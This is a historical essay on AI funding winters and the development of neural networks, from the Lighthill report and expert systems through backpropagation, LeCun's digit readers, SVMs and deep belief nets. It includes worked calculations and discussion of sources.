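Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program looks for a proof by trying ten moves at each step. To find a ten-step proof, it might have to try up to 10 billion sequences. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten. Programs avoided this growth only when people gave them a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that used detailed chemical knowledge to work out the structure of molecules.

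Neural networks were not Lighthill's main target. He treated them as models of the brain, as Rosenblatt had described the perceptron, and accepted that speculative theorists could be useful if they learned the biology. He was less hopeful about machines that learn to do practical jobs. To him, learning to recognize words from more and more speakers seemed feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach".

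John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974) that Lighthill's categories left out the main purpose of AI, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a machine or a brain. Early chess programmers, for example, assumed that how a program scored positions mattered most, but they found by experiment that its choice of which lines of play to examine mattered more. This was a discovery about problem solving, whether or not it was useful to industry or biology.

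McCarthy also wrote that AI researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion, and that most of their tricks were meant to reduce it. This defense is less convincing, since researchers could know about the problem without having solved it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general methods and that AI had been "only moderately successful". He complained that too many researchers made a computer do something new and published this without explaining how it worked.

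McCarthy and Lighthill also met in a televised debate. McCarthy recalled arguing that scientists had studied turbulence, a central problem in Lighthill's field, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy regretted that the BBC left out this exchange, because he thought it might have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

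In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar argued that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. In Agar's view, Lighthill was therefore likely to judge research on intelligence for its own sake harshly in any survey he wrote. Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented his report as independent. Lighthill's expenses covered 39 days' work.

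In an earlier report for the council, Michie had drawn AI as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his own map of the field from Michie's drawing, directly or indirectly.

Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. This is plausible if Lighthill was steered towards a conclusion, but that wouldn't make his criticisms wrong. Two of the four people who replied in the same volume largely agreed with him: the computer scientist Roger Needham, and Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the department Lighthill criticized.

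Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. Some work continued, and in 1982 Lighthill claimed that practical AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report because Michie had moved to the sidelines. That same year, Needham recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The government's mood was changing by then, and AI soon received new money through the Alvey program, Britain's response to a Japanese computer project.

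### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh thinks the idea of a general AI winter from 1974 to 1980 comes more from online summaries than from historical research. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The term "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the decade.

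He argues that the losses fell on a few elite laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches. Only those laboratories had received large contracts by informal agreement, so most of the growing number of researchers elsewhere had no such money to lose.

These figures show that people did not desert AI in the 1970s. They are much weaker evidence about funding, because anyone with a passing interest could join SIGART, and many members were developers or researchers in other fields. A laboratory could lose half its budget while the group's membership rose. The figures also provide very little evidence about Britain. Haigh (2025), in *History of artificial intelligence*, describes his series as focused on AI as a brand, which membership and word counts measure well.

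The growth may also reflect the growth of computer science. SIGART's membership rose by a little over 20% a year between 1973 and 1978. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970-71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. By this measure, AI grew roughly as fast as computer science. Its growth looks more impressive next to that of the ACM, which was growing slowly.

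The best argument for the older view starts with the cost of computers. A researcher in the 1970s could join a society cheaply but could not afford a machine large enough for serious experiments. If ARPA did spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined, its tighter rules affected a large share of the world's experimental work. The laboratories it supported were also unusually productive. MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the main international AI conference in 1977, when nearly a thousand people attended.

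A complete record of AI budgets would do more than membership lists to settle the dispute over AI winters. On the available evidence, "winter" fairly describes what happened to basic research in Britain, and perhaps to the handshake contracts at ARPA, but not the whole field, which kept attracting people.

The growth of AI did little for neural networks, because newcomers learned symbolic AI and could complete their training having hardly heard of the perceptron. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), another column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The most widely used of these books, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks. Its main rival, Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences because no attempt had met with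 "any degree of success".

### How an expert system works

Lighthill had concluded from DENDRAL that programs do best when they contain a lot of knowledge about one subject, and the next boom began with that idea. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped create DENDRAL at Stanford, promoted such programs as "expert systems". He claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional.

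An expert system has a set of rules and an inference engine, a program that finds and applies the rules whose conditions are true. Knowledge engineers write the rules. They interview experts, write down how the experts seem to make decisions, and test the result on known cases. When the system gets a case wrong, they trace the chain of rules that led to the error and ask the expert what to change.

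Suppose that a computer company wants to check its customers' orders and has three rules:

1. If an order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If the cabinet has no room for a controller on the order, add a second cabinet.
3. If there is a second cabinet, add a power supply for it.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose cabinet is full. A rule-based program applies one rule to add a controller, a second to add a cabinet to hold it, and a third to add a power supply. It stops when no more rules apply. The program can also list the rules that led it to add the power supply, which a neural network cannot do.

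When the company starts selling a drive with a built-in controller, the first rule still adds a separate one, which triggers the other two rules, and the customer pays for three things he does not need. Somebody has to notice the error, rewrite the first rule, and check every other rule that mentions controllers. If the company starts selling tape drives before anybody has written rules for them, the system approves orders without the necessary parts. A human clerk might suspect that something was missing, but the engine can only apply its rules.

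The best-known real system did this job for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it, and its first version, XCON, had 480 rules, which form 114,960 pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, but an engineer who changes one rule has to find out which others depend on it. DEC's products kept changing, so engineers had to keep repeating this work.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Even if each employee cost $200,000 a year, the staff would have cost about $12 million, so the systems were probably worth having if DEC's figure was right. But few companies had a problem so large, or could find and pay so many specialists. Many had bought expert systems to spend less on experts, but then had to hire specialists to maintain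 them.

Douglas Lenat tried to overcome the narrowness of expert systems by giving a program common sense. In his Cyc project, he set out to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, which he expected to take about 2,000 person-years. After that, the program was supposed to learn by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Lenat's original vision was not realized, partly because Cyc's builders could not make so much knowledge consistent.

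### The boom and the 1984 warning

XCON's apparent savings attracted other companies. By 1985 they were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI, mostly on their own departments. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run the Lisp programming language. Peter Hart, an SRI researcher who started an expert system company, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week.

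Governments also invested in AI because they feared competition from Japan. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum campaigned for a national American response and warned that Japan might otherwise overtake the US in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles.

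DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing program in 1983. It offered Congress specific military products, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. In its plan, DARPA assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be good enough once computers became faster. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

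In 1984, while AI was still receiving heavy funding, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of a "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He described a worst case for the next five years, which he thought unlikely, and said some people called it the "AI Winter". The name came from nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the Earth.

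Much of his worst case came true, though some of it took longer than five years.

| McDermott's scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Self-driving vehicles fail and Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA gave up the main vehicle project at the end of 1987 and cut the program, though its speech research went well |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere | It ended in 1992 without reaching its original goals |
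| Every startup fails | Most LISP companies had failed by the early 1990s, and the surviving expert system companies shrank or changed their products |
| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field |
| No money is available for anything connected with AI | US funding fell sharply, but South Korean funding kept rising |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many worked under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" |

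This time both funding for AI and interest in it fell, at least in the US and Britain. Haigh calls this decline the real AI winter and dates it to the two decades after the late 1980s. By 2010, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak. Haigh adds in a later column that attendance at AI conferences did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

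Some of the work survived the collapse. DARPA helped fund Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project, which became an important basis for later self-driving vehicles. The battle management part of Strategic Computing produced a logistics planner for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA later said the planner had repaid all the money the agency had ever invested in AI. Although DARPA was judging its own success, its estimate makes it hard to call the whole program a waste.

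### Overpromising and other causes

Researchers and sponsors made extravagant promises before each of these cuts. Those promises explain why people were disappointed, but they explain less well why the funding stopped when it did or why other fields with ambitious promises did not collapse.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began with bold claims that others doubted, and university researchers helped turn both into commercial software. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because customers could use the products for ordinary business records, but most customers struggled to use expert systems without hiring specialists. Optimistic predictions about computer graphics also did no lasting harm, since the technology eventually exceeded them. Big promises seem dangerous mainly when the product does not fulfill them before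 its sponsor loses patience.

Cheaper computers explain the end of the Lisp machine but not the failure of expert systems. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run LISP well, and some desktop computers were becoming powerful enough too. Buyers no longer had a reason to pay for special hardware, and the Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared within a year. Cheaper hardware should have helped expert systems by making them less expensive to run, but their market shrank anyway, which suggests that the cost of writing and maintaining the rules was the problem.

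Science policy had its largest effect in the 1970s. The demand for military relevance applied to basic research in general, and would have made ARPA's relaxed contracts hard to defend even if AI had kept more of its promises. Lighthill's preference for practical research had a similar effect in Britain. Neither can explain the cuts to machine translation or Strategic Computing, because sponsors had justified both by their practical uses from the start.

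AI's dependence on a few sponsors made these problems worse. Three agencies paid for most American machine translation and took advice from the same committee, while Michie's department relied heavily on one research council. When Jack Schwarz took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, he dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and made deep cuts to AI. A database company with thousands of customers could withstand losing one, but symbolic AI had few products that could have given it the same protection. Perceptron research had earlier depended on ONR in a similar way.

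The loss of faith in symbolic AI made room for other methods. Researchers had begun to revive neural networks in the mid-1980s, at the height of the expert system boom. By the early 2010s, the AI community had spread from two main general conferences to about a dozen, some devoted to robots, computer vision or neural networks.

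## 1970-2005: backpropagation, the first products and a second loss of interest

Backpropagation solved the problem that Widrow, Rosenblatt and the SRI group had been unable to solve in the 1960s. It calculates how much each weight in a multilayer network contributed to the error, including the weights that feed hidden units. Several people had worked it out by the mid-1970s, but it drew large numbers of researchers back to neural networks only after 1986. Over the next decade, networks learned to pronounce English, read handwritten checks and play backgammon almost as well as the best human players. Even so, by 2000 many machine learning researchers had turned to other methods.

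### How backpropagation works

The method needs units whose output y rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. These units follow the curve y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the unit's weighted sum minus its threshold. If z rises slightly, y rises by y(1 − y) times as much. This slope is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and approaches zero as y nears 0 or 1.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, defined the error E as half the squared difference between each output and its target, summed over all outputs and examples. To reduce E by gradient descent, they needed its derivative with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which E changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative.

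The chain rule of calculus provides the derivatives. A weight affects a unit's sum, the sum affects the unit's output, and the output affects E, so the effect of the weight on E is the product of three separate effects. For a weight that feeds an output unit with target d, they are:

- y − d, the effect of the output on the error;
- y(1 − y), the effect of the sum on the output;
- the signal arriving through the weight, which is the effect of the weight on the sum.

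The product of y − d and y(1 − y) is the unit's error signal, δ. A hidden unit has no target, so it has no y − d. It affects the error only through the units it feeds, so its effect is the sum of those units' δ values, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Multiplying this sum by the hidden unit's own slope gives its δ, and the same calculation then works for the layer before it.

A network with two inputs, hidden units A and B, and one output unit is learning XOR. The training example is (1,1), so the target is 0. All thresholds stay at zero to keep the arithmetic short, although a real network would learn them too.

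The calculation starts with the inputs and works forward. Unit A has incoming weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so its sum is 1.0 and its output is 0.731. Unit B has weights of −0.3 and 0.8, which give a sum of 0.5 and an output of 0.622. The output unit has a weight of 1 on A and −0.5 on B. Its sum is 0.420 and its output is 0.603, so E is 0.182.

Backpropagation then works backward from the output unit, where δ is 0.603 × 0.603 × 0.397 = 0.144. For A, δ is 0.144 × 1 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.028, and for B it is 0.144 × (−0.5) × 0.622 × 0.378 = −0.017. The derivative for each weight is the δ of the unit it feeds into, times the signal it carries. With a step size of 1, each new weight is the old weight minus its derivative.

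| Weight | Old value | Derivative | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 to A | 0.6 | 0.028 | 0.572 |
| Input 2 to A | 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.372 |
| Input 1 to B | −0.3 | −0.017 | −0.283 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.8 | −0.017 | 0.817 |
| A to output | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.894 |
| B to output | −0.5 | 0.090 | −0.590 |

With the new weights, the output is 0.568 and E is 0.161. E fell by 0.0210, close to the 0.0214 predicted from the derivatives. Unit A had raised the output, so its incoming weights fell, while B had lowered it, so its incoming weights rose. Each weight changed in proportion to its effect on E, so Rosenblatt's random choices were unnecessary.

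Backpropagation also takes little computation, because it finds all the derivatives in one backward pass, with about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The more obvious method is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure the change in error, but a network with 18,000 weights would need 18,000 extra runs for a single step. Minsky had once experimented with an unpublished "jitters" machine that found its derivatives one at a time like this, and it learned very badly. As late as 1982, the mathematician Philip Wolfe complained that people commonly overestimated the computation needed for derivatives by assuming that each one required a separate run.

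### Who invented it, and who turned it down

By the early 1960s, engineers had a method closely related to backpropagation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces backpropagation to control theory, especially to work by Arthur Bryson and his collaborators from 1962 on. A pilot's early adjustment affects where an aircraft ends up by changing its position at every point along the way, much as a weight in an early layer affects a network's output through the later layers. Control engineers found the best adjustments by working backward from the end of the flight.

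Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described the general method in his master's thesis in 1970. According to Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, the idea came to Linnainmaa one afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He wanted to know how rounding errors in a long computer calculation affect its result. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, credits him with the first efficient version for arbitrary networks of calculations, but notes that he did not mention neural networks. Linnainmaa published some of the results in English only in 1976, and few people noticed until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. The method may be older than the thesis, since Griewank also mentions a use in chemical engineering about five years earlier.

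Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, was thinking about neural networks from the start. According to Yuxi Liu's *The Backstory of Backpropagation*, which collects the inventors' own accounts, Werbos tried to interest his thesis committee in the method around 1971. The committee doubted that it would work. Among the doubters was Larry Ho, who had written a book with Bryson that some people now cite as the origin of backpropagation. When Werbos returned with a simpler version for multilayer perceptrons, the committee agreed that it would work but thought it too simple for a Harvard doctorate.

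Werbos's committee had told him to find a reputable supporter, so he also went to see Minsky. Werbos remembered Minsky saying that everybody knew a neuron sends only 0s and 1s, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists. Minsky remembered the idea too, but gave a different objection, and he may well have raised both at the time. He said he had thought the idea impractical because it learned slowly and he expected it to get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that is better than any nearby set but not good enough.

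Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by applying backpropagation to a forecast of nationalism for the political scientist Karl Deutsch. In 1981 he described its use for neural networks at a conference. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, considers this the first efficient application of the method to neural networks.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 while trying to extend Widrow and Hoff's rule to more than one layer. He told Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it would not work and first cited Rosenblatt's proof that a fixed rule can never make identical hidden units differ. Starting with small random weights avoids this problem because the units differ from the start.

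Hinton also objected that backpropagation would get stuck in local minima, and he went back to the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units that he had invented with Terrence Sejnowski. After more than a year he found that Boltzmann machines were very slow and got stuck too. His students refused to program backpropagation because they thought neurons could not send each other real numbers, so he programmed it himself in a weekend. Even Rumelhart had so little confidence in the method that he lectured on something else in 1983.

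David Parker in the US and Yann LeCun in France published similar methods in 1985. Werbos suspected that word of his idea had reached the San Diego group, but Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of him. Liu concludes that Werbos most deserves credit as the originator because he was early and because neural network researchers then took up his work. Being early is a good reason, but the claim that researchers took up his work is doubtful, since by Liu's own account the 1986 paper made the method widely known. Nothing suggests that the paper depended on Werbos's work.

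So many people thought of backpropagation that it is puzzling that neural network researchers didn't use it in the 1960s. Liu's favorite explanation is bad luck, but it is probably more important that each group had only some of the parts. Widrow had gradient descent but kept hidden units whose output jumped between two values. Rosenblatt's group had a smooth unit by 1963 but never tried gradient descent. Combining the two looked wrong to people who thought of a neuron as an on-off device, and even Hinton's students still thought of it that way.

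Papert thought discovering backpropagation earlier would have made no difference. He said in an interview that everybody already knew about gradient descent, and that anyone who had wanted to work on backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s would not have got much funding. Werbos's troubles support his claim about the 1970s. But Widrow said his group, which did have funding in the early 1960s, would have "given our eye teeth" for such a method then.

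### What the hidden units learned

Rumelhart and colleagues wanted to show that hidden units could learn useful features on their own. They trained one network, with two hidden units, to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its center. It learned the task after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns.

In the solution, each hidden unit's weights on mirror-image inputs had the same size but opposite signs, so a symmetrical pattern canceled out and left both hidden units off. The sizes were in the ratio 4:1:2 from one end of the row to the center, so each combination of active inputs on one side gave a different total that only its mirror image could cancel. For any asymmetrical pattern, one of the hidden units came on and switched the output off.

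Another network learned the relationships in two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to output the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't indicate anyone's nationality or generation. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mainly distinguished the two nationalities, another represented generation, and a third represented the branch of the family.

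The network also gave the right answers for the four facts left out of its training. Four is a tiny test, but the result is believable because most of the hidden units did not depend on nationality, so what the network learned about one family also applied to the other.

Rumelhart and colleagues had only their experience to go on when they discussed local minima. Their networks rarely got stuck in one, except when they had barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections usually gave gradient descent a way around it.

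Minsky and Papert were not persuaded. In a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, they noted that a network had needed 45,200 presentations to learn parity for four inputs. They accepted that gradient descent worked on easy problems but said it usually became impractical on large ones. No theory contradicted this claim, and none of the networks so far was large.

### The boom of the late 1980s

This time their criticism did not keep people away. A neural network meeting in Santa Barbara had 60 participants in 1985, and one in Snowbird, Utah, had 160 the following year. A speaker at Snowbird mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963. Widrow was in the audience, but nobody recognized him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. A conference in San Diego drew 1,500 people in 1987, and its successor drew 2,200 in 1988.

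DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks and made Widrow its director. The study proposed an eight-year program costing $390 million. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had sponsored it, said the technology was "more important than the atom bomb", a claim as grand as any made for the perceptron in 1958. But DARPA, which had just been disappointed by expert systems, approved only $33 million over 28 months. Craig Fields, a senior official at the agency, called the program a gamble. He said DARPA believed that large networks would do well on large problems, but the theory was not good enough to support that belief.

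The network that impressed people most was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg described it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. It received seven letters at a time and was trained to produce the sound of the middle one. The surrounding letters helped determine, for instance, whether a c should sound like a k or an s.

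They trained it on 1,024 words of a first-grader's conversation that other researchers had transcribed phonetically. At first the network babbled, using the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. After ten passes through the words people could understand it, and after 50 it got 95% of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same child it got 78%. If its mistakes were independent, it would have pronounced fewer than a third of new five-letter words without error, though many of its mistakes substituted a similar sound. Sejnowski later trained a version on 18,000 dictionary words, and it got 92% of the sounds right in 2,000 others.

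NETtalk also worked without precise weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that randomly changing every weight by up to 0.5 hardly affected its performance, and they estimated that each weight needed only about 16 possible values. This was encouraging because Minsky and Papert had warned that some problems need an enormous range of weights.

The voice audiences heard came from DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesizer with hand-written pronunciation rules. NETtalk, which never became a product, supplied only the sequence of sounds. DECtalk's rules were more accurate, but enthusiasts pointed out that DECtalk had taken some 15 years of research and NETtalk only a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, replied that the part that turned letters into sounds had taken three years.

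### Digits, checks and backgammon

LeCun moved to Bell Laboratories and built a network that was closer to practical use. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), he and his colleagues described how it read single digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo post office. A separate program had already found each ZIP code, divided it into digits and scaled each digit to 16 by 16 pixels.

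The network was convolutional, which means that units at different positions share the same weights. A unit in its first layer received a patch of 5 by 5 points and could learn to detect, for example, a short diagonal stroke. Another 63 units applied the same 25 weights to other patches, so they detected the same stroke elsewhere in the image. The Mark I had to learn a shape again in each new position. Minos had dealt with this by copying hand-made masks, but LeCun's network learned its own masks.

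Sharing weights also left fewer to learn. The network had 1,256 units and 64,660 connections, but only 9,760 separate weights and thresholds. After 23 passes through 7,291 training digits, which took three days on a workstation, it misread 5.0% of 2,007 new digits. Rejecting the 12% of digits it classified least confidently lowered the error rate on the rest to 1%.

Such networks were useful to banks because they could reject checks they were likely to misread, leaving those to a clerk. A machine that reads the amounts on half of all checks saves half the typing, as long as it hardly ever gets one wrong. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reported that banks considered a check reader worthwhile if it read 50% of checks correctly and got 1% wrong. On 646 business checks, the paper's check reader read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and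 rejected 17%. The company NCR put it into service in American banks in 1996.

The often-repeated figure that the system read over 10% of all US checks by the late 1990s comes from its developers, and there seems to be no independent count. LeCun repeated it in *Deep Learning* (2015), a review he wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Hinton. The 1998 paper reported only that the system read several million checks a day. The Federal Reserve estimated that Americans wrote more than 40 billion checks in 2000, or about 160 million per working day, and several million is a few percent of that. Either banks adopted the system very quickly after 1998, or the 10% figure is too high.

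Gerald Tesauro at IBM was using networks to play backgammon. His Neurogammon learned from positions that experts had judged, and it beat seven other programs at the 1989 Computer Olympiad in London. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself, so nobody had to provide the right moves.

TD-Gammon's network estimated each player's chance of winning from a position. If it put White's chance at 60% before a move and 52% after it, the program used backpropagation to move the earlier estimate toward 52%. The later estimate was usually slightly more accurate because the game was closer to its end. At the end of a game, the actual result replaced the later estimate. Over many games, information about who won spread back from the final positions to the openings.

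One version, with 80 hidden units, had played 1.5 million games against itself when it lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Because backgammon involves dice, 40 games are too few to establish which of them was better, but the program was clearly among the strongest players in the world. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices. Later versions also received some hand-designed information about the position. The same approach did much less well at chess and Go.

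The neural networks that read checks and played backgammon were useful before 2000, but each did one narrow job in which the input had a fixed form and the right answer was easy to define. Their success did not make neural networks the obvious choice for a new problem.

### Why more layers did not help

Backpropagation works in principle for any number of layers, but Schmidhuber recounts that by the late 1980s people had found that adding hidden layers often brought no improvement. Many took comfort in a theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. Like Rosenblatt's proof that a perceptron can represent any classification, the theorem does not establish how many units are enough or whether training will find the weights.

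In a 1991 diploma thesis, Sepp Hochreiter identified a major reason why deep networks were hard to train. As the error signal passes backward, each layer multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of a unit's curve. Since the slope is never more than 0.25, a layer with a weight of 1 cuts the signal to a quarter or less. The table shows what happens to the signal in a chain with one unit per layer when every unit is at the steepest part of its curve.

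| Layers back | Signal left if every weight is 1 | Signal left if every weight is 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.00000095 | 58 |

With weights of 1, the signal is about a million times weaker after ten layers. If a weight near the output needs 1,000 updates to reach a good value, a weight ten layers back that has to move as far would need about a billion. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. With weights of 6, the signal grows from layer to layer instead, and the corrections become too large. But large weights also tend to push units toward 0 or 1, where the slope is far below 0.25 and the signal vanishes again.

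Schmidhuber supervised Hochreiter's thesis and is not a neutral judge of its importance, but Bengio and colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994. The problem was worst in recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in at the next step and so behave like networks with one layer for every step. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported in 1996 that some of the tests researchers used for these networks were easier to solve by guessing random weights until a set worked.

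They also developed a remedy for recurrent networks, long short-term memory, which they published in 1997. It gives a network units that carry a value forward unchanged from one step to the next. The error signal is then multiplied by 1 on the way back, so it does not shrink. This did not help ordinary networks with many layers, and most people kept using one or two hidden layers.

Data was scarce too. LeCun's 1989 network misread 0.14% of its training digits but 5.0% of new ones. Such a gap usually means that a network has partly memorized its examples and would benefit from more of them. Standard statistics suggested that a network with more weights than training examples would do badly on new ones, and people told Sejnowski that NETtalk would fail for this reason. Testing a larger network took more labeled data, which was expensive to collect, and more training time. NETtalk's computer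 could train a network of 10,000 weights on only about two letters per second.

### Support vector machines

The main competitor came from LeCun's own laboratory. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik introduced what soon became known as the support vector machine, or SVM. It finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. For AND, that boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, whereas Rosenblatt's rule stopped at a line through one of the points.

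An SVM deals with classes that are not linearly separable by adding products of the inputs. XOR, for example, becomes linearly separable with x₁x₂ as a third input, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the right answer in all four cases.

An image of 16 by 16 pixels has about 186 million products of up to four pixel values, too many to calculate one by one. But an SVM only needs to compare images in pairs. For two images x and z, (1 + x·z)⁴ combines the effects of all those products and takes only a few hundred multiplications to calculate.

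For on-off images, these products are the masks that Minsky and Papert used in their proofs. An SVM learns one weighted sum of fixed features, so it is closer to the simple perceptron than to a multilayer network. It improved on the perceptron by replacing random wiring with better features and by using a better way of choosing among the possible solutions.

SVMs also had the theory that networks lacked. Vapnik linked the expected error on new examples to the width of the margin instead of the number of weights, which explained why an SVM with 186 million features need not overfit. SVM training also can't get stuck in a local minimum, so two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. A person training a network had to choose the number of layers and units, the step size and when to stop, and could get a different result each time.

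Handwritten digits were the standard test for both methods. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) used essentially the same postal digits as LeCun. The other results in the table are for MNIST, a larger collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits. They come from LeCun's 1998 paper, *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines* (DeCoste and Schölkopf, 2002), and *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003).

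| Test | Errors, convolutional network | Errors, SVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postal digits, 1995 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| MNIST, 1998 | 0.95% | 1.1% |
| MNIST with distorted copies added to the training data, 1998 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| The same, best results of 2002 and 2003 | 0.4% | 0.56% |

*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* quotes Hinton as saying that SVMs did better on handwritten digits, and that the machine learning community therefore "really lost interest in backpropagation". SVMs did do better on the postal digits, but only by about 18 images out of 2,000. On MNIST the two were close, and by 2003 the neural network was ahead. But LeCun's networks had a structure designed for images, while the SVM of 1995 would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. SVMs were attractive even when they did not win, because they were a general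 method that nearly matched a specialized one, with less trouble and better theory.

Simard and his colleagues wrote that neural networks had fallen out of favor over the previous five years. They cited evidence from NIPS, a conference founded in 1987 during the neural network boom. In 2000 its organizers pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, while papers on SVMs were more likely. This shows where the field thought the interesting work was, though it doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced, since the best researchers may have moved to SVMs first. Interest remained low even after Simard's network set the record on MNIST.

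In March 1995 Vapnik bet Larry Jackel, who managed the group at Bell Laboratories, a dinner that by March 2005 nobody in his right mind would still use neural networks like those of 1995. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks worked as well as they did, and both men lost.

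## 2006-2026: how neural networks became the standard method of AI

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues reported a new way to train neural networks with several hidden layers. Within a few years, researchers found that they usually didn't need this method, but it had persuaded people to try deep networks again. By 2012, deep networks were beating the best rival methods at recognizing speech and objects in photographs.

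### Training one layer at a time

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) returned to the Boltzmann machine, the network of randomly switching units that Hinton had worked on before backpropagation. They used a restricted version with a layer of visible units for the pixels, a layer of hidden units, and no connections within a layer. It learns to reproduce its training images in four steps:

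1. An image sets the visible units. Each hidden unit then switches on at random, with a probability that rises with its weighted sum.
2. The hidden units send signals back through the same weights, which produces a rough reconstruction of the image.
3. The hidden units respond again, this time to the reconstruction.
4. A weight rises if its pixel and its hidden unit were both on for the real image, and falls if both were on for the reconstruction.

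Once the reconstructions resemble the real images, the rises and falls cancel out on average. The researcher then freezes the weights, treats the patterns in the hidden layer as a new set of images, and trains a second layer on them in the same way. No error signal has to pass back through several layers, where it could vanish. When every layer has sensible weights, a slower procedure adjusts them all together.

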